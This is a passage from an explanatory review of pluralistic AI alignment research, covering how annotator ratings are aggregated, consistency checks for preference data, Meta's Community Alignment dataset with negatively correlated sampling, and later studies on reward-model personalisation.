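Averaging is the more informative comparison because, like majority vote, it leaves one label per response, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. Using all the ratings seems to be what matters, whether or not the disagreement stays visible in the data. If two people firmly deny that a response is toxic and a third firmly says that it is, averaging preserves a mild concern that majority vote discards.

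Majority voting also works poorly with three raters and five possible answers. If the raters answer "disagree", "neutral" and "strongly agree", there is no majority, and the procedure breaks the tie at random. This probably happened often, which would explain why majority voting did little better than taking one rating at random.

These dissenters don't necessarily belong to a minority in the population. With three raters per response, a dissenter is one person who answered differently, and who may side with the majority on the next response. The experiment supports using every rating to reduce toxicity as measured by GPT-4o-mini, but it didn't measure whether any minority was better off.

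### Rating scales and training methods

Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for binary ones. The difference between the five-point and binary scales had a p-value of 0.014. In principle, a finer scale could help a minority with strong preferences, because it records some of the intensity that a binary choice loses. But participants answered only on the five-point scale, and the researchers created the other two by merging its categories afterwards. The binary version also dropped neutral answers, so it had less data as well as less detail.

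Another experiment compared DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores several responses to the same prompt against one another and trains the model toward the better ones. The "group" is this set of responses, not a group of people. With ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness combined, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084. GRPO lowered toxicity by 0.020 (p = 0.045) and raised emotional awareness by 0.029 (p = 0.034). Such results can depend heavily on settings like the learning rate, so this is limited evidence that DPO is generally better for combining values.

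DPO also reduced toxicity less when the data covered a second value. Training on toxicity alone reduced it by 0.243, about 1.5 times as much as training on the combined data. This is consistent with Im and Li's prediction that learning slows when a dataset covers more values. The results fit less well with their assumption that values point in separate directions, because training on toxicity alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as the 0.083 from training on emotional awareness.

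### Accuracy gaps in existing reward models

Measuring how well a reward model agrees with each group comes closer to measuring how well it serves that group. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) audited a range of leading reward models across nine attributes, including age, gender and ethnicity. They measured how closely each model agreed with members of each group, and whether it favoured responses associated with particular groups. They found significant differences between groups, and proposed what they describe as the first method for reducing them.

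How much any such repair can help depends on what causes the gap. If a reward model has seen too few examples of what a group likes, more data or more weight for that group can raise its accuracy without much harm to others. But if the groups' preferences conflict directly, closing the gap can make the model less accurate for one of them. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of another prefer A to B. A pooled reward model that ranks A first is right for 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. Choosing at random would give both groups 50% accuracy, but the first group would lose 20 percentage points and the second would gain 20.

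A gap can also arise because one group's answers are harder to predict. If members of one group agree with their own majority 80% of the time and members of another do so 65% of the time, a model that always predicted each group's majority answer would still be 15 points less accurate for the second group. The less predictable group may have more varied tastes, or its members may have answered carelessly. If they were careless, the gap is weak evidence of how well the model serves them.

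### Are the answers preferences at all?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should settle this before deciding how to combine answers. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question months apart. These people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

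Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' answers into four types, each of which calls for a different response:

- A non-attitude has no preference behind it. Developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that people form on the spot from whatever happens to stand out. It is partly informative, but may change with the wording.
- A measurement artifact comes from the task itself, for example when someone misreads it. The remedy is to fix the task or screen annotators.
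- A genuine preference is the only type that suits methods for representing different groups.

They propose four consistency checks: asking the same question again later, rewording it, swapping the order of the two responses, and comparing answers to several questions about the same value. None of these checks can detect annotators who interpret a question consistently but differently from one another. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every check and still disagree. Detecting such differences requires interviews or statistical tests of whether a question means the same thing to different groups.

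In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which the same participant rated two nearly identical exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them, or 20%. They examined 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the message, reply and model were identical, and classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. One participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

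These percentages describe only the ratings that failed the check, not PRISM as a whole. The classification also relied partly on subject matter, which helps explain why every inconsistency about generic content counted as a non-attitude. Participants usually rated a reply next to others, and they might reasonably give a greeting 100 beside three poor replies and 50 beside three better ones. An unstable score therefore doesn't always mean an unstable preference between two responses.

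In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the rest, and removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency is biased in one direction, so it won't average out as random noise would.

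The consistency check could cause part of that bias. People who rate near the top of the scale have less room to contradict themselves. Someone who gives every prompt 100 always passes, while someone who gives two equivalent prompts 40 and 60 fails at a threshold of 15 points. Filtering out inconsistent raters could therefore remove people with a more permissive view of harm, who might be a real minority. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model.

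### What should count as a group?

Random answers can make groups appear where none exist. Suppose 100 annotators with no preferences each answer ten questions about risk by tossing a coin. About 11 of them will choose the same side at least eight times, roughly half for caution and half for risk. A developer looking for hidden groups might take them for a cautious minority and a risk-loving one. If these people answered ten new questions the same way, only about one in 18 would choose their earlier side at least eight times again.

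Random answers can also hide real groups. Suppose 90% of one group and 10% of another prefer the risky answer, but people choose by coin toss 30% of the time. The recorded shares would then be 78% and 22%, a gap of 56 points instead of 80. In PRISM, if a fifth of choices were random picks among four replies, the favourite model's 45% share would be 50% among the remaining choices.

In PluriHarms, annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of their inconsistency. This is somewhat reassuring for comparisons between large demographic groups, because random answers would probably blur their differences more often than create them. Random answers are more likely to distort comparisons between small groups or groups that an algorithm finds in people's answers. Even a reliable difference may come from how people interpret a term. In the study by Ali and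 colleagues, Black participants may have wanted different responses than white participants did, or they may have wanted the same responses but applied the term "emotionally aware" more generously.

Neither explanation can be distinguished from chance for an individual in that study, because participants rated each of their five responses only once. A developer who can afford 12,000 answers could use 600 of them to ask people earlier questions again, some reworded and some with the responses in reverse order. If Carla still picks the risky answer, her preference is evidence of a minority, even if she is the same age, gender and ethnicity as Ana.

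## The Community Alignment dataset: more annotators need more varied responses

Carla can pick a risky answer only if she is shown one. If the model that writes the responses always gives cautious advice, the dataset can include thousands of annotators like Carla and still contain no evidence that they prefer risky advice.

Zhang and colleagues, who built the Community Alignment dataset at Meta, argue that this problem is common. In their example, a user tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model hardly ever writes the first kind, annotators can't show that they prefer it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the same point about feedback in general.

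### Choices that carry no information

Suppose again that Ana's weights are −2 for riskiness and 1 for politeness, Carla's are 2 and 1, and 20% of annotators are like Carla. Asked how to invest some savings, the model writes two answers that both recommend government bonds. They are equally cautious, but the first is more polite by 1 point. The probability of picking the first is

$$\sigma(w_{\text{risk}} \times 0 + 1 \times 1) = 73\%$$

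for everyone, because the weight on riskiness is multiplied by zero. The annotators would split 73 to 27 whether people like Carla made up none of the population, a fifth or half, and whether 100 people answered or a million. Recording who gave each answer wouldn't help either, so separate reward models and shared reward features would have nothing to work with.

Responses that differ only slightly are nearly as uninformative. If two equally polite responses differ by 0.1 in riskiness, Carla picks the riskier one 55% of the time and Ana picks it 45% of the time. If they differ by 1, Carla picks it 88% of the time and Ana 12%. On average, about 76 choices between responses that differ by 0.1 provide as much evidence of whose taste a person shares as one choice between responses that differ by 1.

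### What 15,000 people chose

To find out how much people's preferences vary, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples were nationally representative by age, gender, education and region, and in the US also by race.

The survey focused on two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which emphasize autonomy, tolerance and participation.

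Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or a wedding toast, and picked one of four responses. One was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. For the other three, the researchers selected by hand a balanced answer and one from each end of a value dimension. About 70% of the prompts used one of the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, and the rest concerned gender roles or individualism. Choosing a secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0.

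In every country, people's average scores clustered around "balanced", but a substantial share of people leaned toward each combination of values. The distributions looked much the same in all five countries, so recruiting in a sixth might add few new preferences for everyday prompts like these.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o compare each answer with the balanced one. In English, almost all the models' scores fell in a secular-rational and self-expressive region that contained only 41% of the human scores. The models leaned less strongly this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

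The 41% figure probably overstates the mismatch. If the two dimensions had equal numbers of prompts, each participant saw about seven on each. The main analysis excluded choices of the default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%, so it counted fewer than three choices per dimension for a typical American. With so few choices, people who picked at random among the other three answers would have average scores centered on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so even people with no preferences would appear to hold a wide range of values. The models' scores vary less partly because each is an average over the whole set of prompts.

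The difference between the centres of the two distributions is more robust, since random choices would not make the models lean to one side. But leaving out the default answer removes many choices by people who liked what the model wrote. Putting those choices back shifted human scores toward self-expression, though a significant part of each country's population still leaned toward survival values.

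### Negatively correlated sampling

The usual way to produce responses for annotators is temperature sampling. The model writes each response separately, drawing each word at random from its learned probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. The responses differ in wording but usually express the same values. When a user told GPT-4o that they were procrastinating and wanted to chat, all four sampled answers began with "Of course!"

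On average across the models, a set of four temperature-sampled responses contained at least one traditional response 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented response 30% of the time. If every response were equally likely to be traditional, the 15% figure would imply a chance of about 4% per response. A set would then need 23 responses to have a 60% chance of containing a traditional one, far more than an annotator can reasonably compare.

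Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They use a single prompt that asks the model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The model writes the second response with the first in its context, so it can avoid repetition. With this prompt, GPT-4o suggested five minutes of work to the procrastinating user in one response and defended slowing down in another.

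The instruction raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and with a survival-oriented one from 30% to 53%, although it mentioned neither value. About 600 of every 1,000 comparisons would include a traditional response, whereas temperature sampling would take 4,000 comparisons to produce as many.

### Can a model learn the value?

The training experiments used 5,463 PRISM prompts for training and 608 for testing, with three sets of responses. Llama-3.3-70B generated one set by temperature sampling and another by negatively correlated sampling. The third set was PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models.

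Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o play an annotator who always favors one value, such as tradition. They then tried four ways of teaching that value to Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Prompt steering puts ten chosen responses in the model's prompt, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the chosen responses. The other two methods add DPO or GRPO after SFT.

GPT-4o also judged how often the adapted model's answers expressed the value better than the original model's, with 50% meaning no change. The table gives the average of the two model sizes:

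| Value | Method | Temperature, one model | Temperature, 21 models | Negatively correlated, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | Prompt steering | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| | SFT | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| | SFT + DPO | 52% | 52% | 67% |
| | SFT + GRPO | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Traditional | Prompt steering | 50% | 51% | 56% |
| | SFT | 50% | 55% | 70% |
| | SFT + DPO | 49% | 55% | 81% |
| | SFT + GRPO | 56% | 59% | 81% |
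| Self-expression | Prompt steering | 59% | 55% | 82% |
| | SFT | 54% | 53% | 74% |
| | SFT + DPO | 63% | 62% | 91% |
| | SFT + GRPO | 50% | 52% | 76% |
| Survival | Prompt steering | 42% | 51% | 48% |
| | SFT | 50% | 61% | 76% |
| | SFT + DPO | 54% | 61% | 83% |
| | SFT + GRPO | 53% | 64% | 84% |

When the responses came from temperature sampling, most rows of the results show no effective steering toward the given value, but Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that every method failed. DPO on temperature samples from one model gave the smaller Llama a win rate of 67.6% for self-expression, and GRPO on responses from 21 models gave it 65.0% for survival values, both with standard errors of about one point. Sampling from 21 models also helped fine-tuning toward traditional and survival values.

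The win rates near 50% mostly reflect ties rather than equal numbers of wins for the two models. If ties count as half a win, the standard errors imply that roughly 90% or more of comparisons for secular-rational values were ties when one model generated the training responses by temperature sampling. When the smaller model learned traditional values by DPO from negatively correlated samples, its win rate of 81.2% corresponds to winning about 63% of comparisons and tying nearly all the rest.

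Negatively correlated sampling clearly fails in one case in the table, prompt steering toward survival values. The smaller model's win rate was 42.8%, so its answers moved away from those values. The original PRISM responses did better, at 49.4%.

With GRPO, some models trained on temperature samples collapsed into refusing requests, so the researchers often used a higher penalty for drifting from the starting model. A higher penalty by itself pushes win rates toward 50%, so the GRPO results also need careful reading. Four of the comparisons between the two ways of sampling from one model used the same penalty, and negatively correlated sampling won all four, by 6 to 32 points.

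The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so disagreement among annotators can't explain why temperature sampling did poorly. But with only one judge, the experiment had no minority. If Ana and Carla were in the same dataset, adding a risky answer would show that 27% of annotators choose it over an equally polite cautious one. A pooled reward model learned nothing about risk when both answers recommended bonds, but it would now learn to penalise the risk Carla wants. More varied responses therefore help her only if the training method also keeps track of who chose what.

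### The dataset

Community Alignment applies the method to real annotators. Its latest version contains 233,319 comparisons made by 3,603 people: 1,192 in India, 703 in Brazil, 672 in the US, 531 in Italy and 505 in France. Zhang and colleagues presented an earlier version with almost 200,000 comparisons at a 2025 workshop. Each comparison is a choice among four responses, so it yields three preference pairs. About two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of all comparisons.

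The median annotator had 26 conversations and made 67 comparisons. In each turn, Llama-3.3-70B generated four responses by negatively correlated sampling, except in the first turn, where one of the four was a default answer.

At least ten people judged the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts. This overlap lets researchers measure how annotators split on a response and compare groups on the same questions. PRISM did not allow that comparison because participants chose their own subjects.

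Ten people is still a small sample for measuring a minority. A random sample of ten has an 18% chance of including anyone from a group that makes up 2% of the population. If two of the ten dissent, the true share of dissenters could be from about 3% to 56%. Combining prompts is more informative because annotators judged many of them, so researchers can check whether the same people dissent each time, which would suggest a lasting minority, or whether the dissenters keep changing.

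The shared prompts probably leave out many of the subjects on which minorities differ most, because the instruction for writing them excluded politics, civil rights, hate speech, and physical and mental health, among others. Annotators could raise politics or religion in their own prompts, but then there was usually no other annotator's answer to compare with theirs.

### Who is missing, and which values

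A data-labelling company hired the annotators and paid them $28 to $90 an hour. All of them needed some English, even those who judged responses in Hindi or Portuguese, because the instructions and explanations were in English. This requirement probably contributed to the annotators' high level of education. In the US, 77% had at least finished post-secondary education, and only 8% had a secondary education or less. People over 55 often struggled with the software. Among the Indian annotators, 69% were men.

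Zhang and colleagues ran a second wave of recruitment to reach underrepresented groups and selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The subset is not balanced by education, and they warn against treating it as fully representative. The data also come from only five countries.

The survey and the training experiments tested only values that the researchers had chosen in advance. In a pilot with about 200 people per country, participants could write their own preferred answers, which reduced the risk of missing an important dimension, but it was small and unrepresentative. For the dataset, Llama-3.3-70B was instructed only to represent diverse values, with no dimensions prescribed, so the variety depends on what the model writes. With four responses per prompt, a value that few people hold may never appear.

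Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have weaker evidence for negatively correlated sampling than against temperature sampling, because they tested the former on only two dimensions. They also didn't have the same annotators judge both kinds of response sets, so the improvement in learning from real people's choices remains untested.

### What later studies learned from the data

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on the balanced English part of the dataset, which has about 770 people and 137,000 preference pairs. They repeatedly left out different annotators and compared predictions for the same pairs with and without those annotators in the training data. The models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most secondary education.

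These people didn't differ noticeably from the others in their English or subjects. Almost all of them came from the second wave, so the gap could reflect their education or something about how that wave was run. Either way, collecting data from an underrepresented group did not make the models equally accurate for new members of that group.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used Community Alignment as a baseline for fitting models to countries. It trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on one country's comparisons and measured how close the model's answers came to that country's profile in GLOBE, a survey of managers' cultural values. The training helped moderately for India but not for Brazil, although Brazil had more training data.

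Agarwal and colleagues' own dataset, PLURAL, consists of synthetic pairs of responses that take opposing positions, built from people's answers to a values survey. In 62% of comparisons, Indian evaluators found the PLURAL-trained model's answers more typical of their country's values than those of the Community Alignment model. In Brazil the figure was 52%, which is no clear difference. Agarwal and colleagues argue that Community Alignment mostly captures preferences about generic assistant answers. Another possible reason for the small effect is that people in the YouGov survey differed much more within countries than between them.

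*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tests individual differences most directly. It fitted a model with shared reward features to data from 200 English-speaking annotators, with a median of 225 preference pairs per person. It then split each person's weights on those features into a part common to everyone and a personal deviation. The full model was built on an existing reward model that predicted 64.0% of choices, and it was about three percentage points more accurate. Removing all the personal deviations changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

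Personalising the model for 60 new users never beat using the common weights, and with only five pairs it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. LoRe did worse than the original reward model. Eldagla and colleagues corresponded with LoRe's developers and report that a bug in the released preprocessing had affected the higher accuracies in the LoRe paper.

On simulated users with opposing tastes, a user's own weights beat another user's by 40 points, so the method could find personal differences when they existed. On Community Alignment and PRISM, the gap was roughly zero. More varied responses and hundreds of pairs per person were therefore not enough for personalisation to help on average.

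The annotators may still have wanted different things. The method represented each response using the internal features of a reward model trained by others. Those features may have lost the qualities on which people differ, as the pooled features tested by Barreto and colleagues apparently had. An average over 200 people can also hide a benefit to a small minority. If personal weights raised accuracy by ten points for four people and did nothing for the other 196, the average would rise by 0.2 points, about the size of the study's margin of error.
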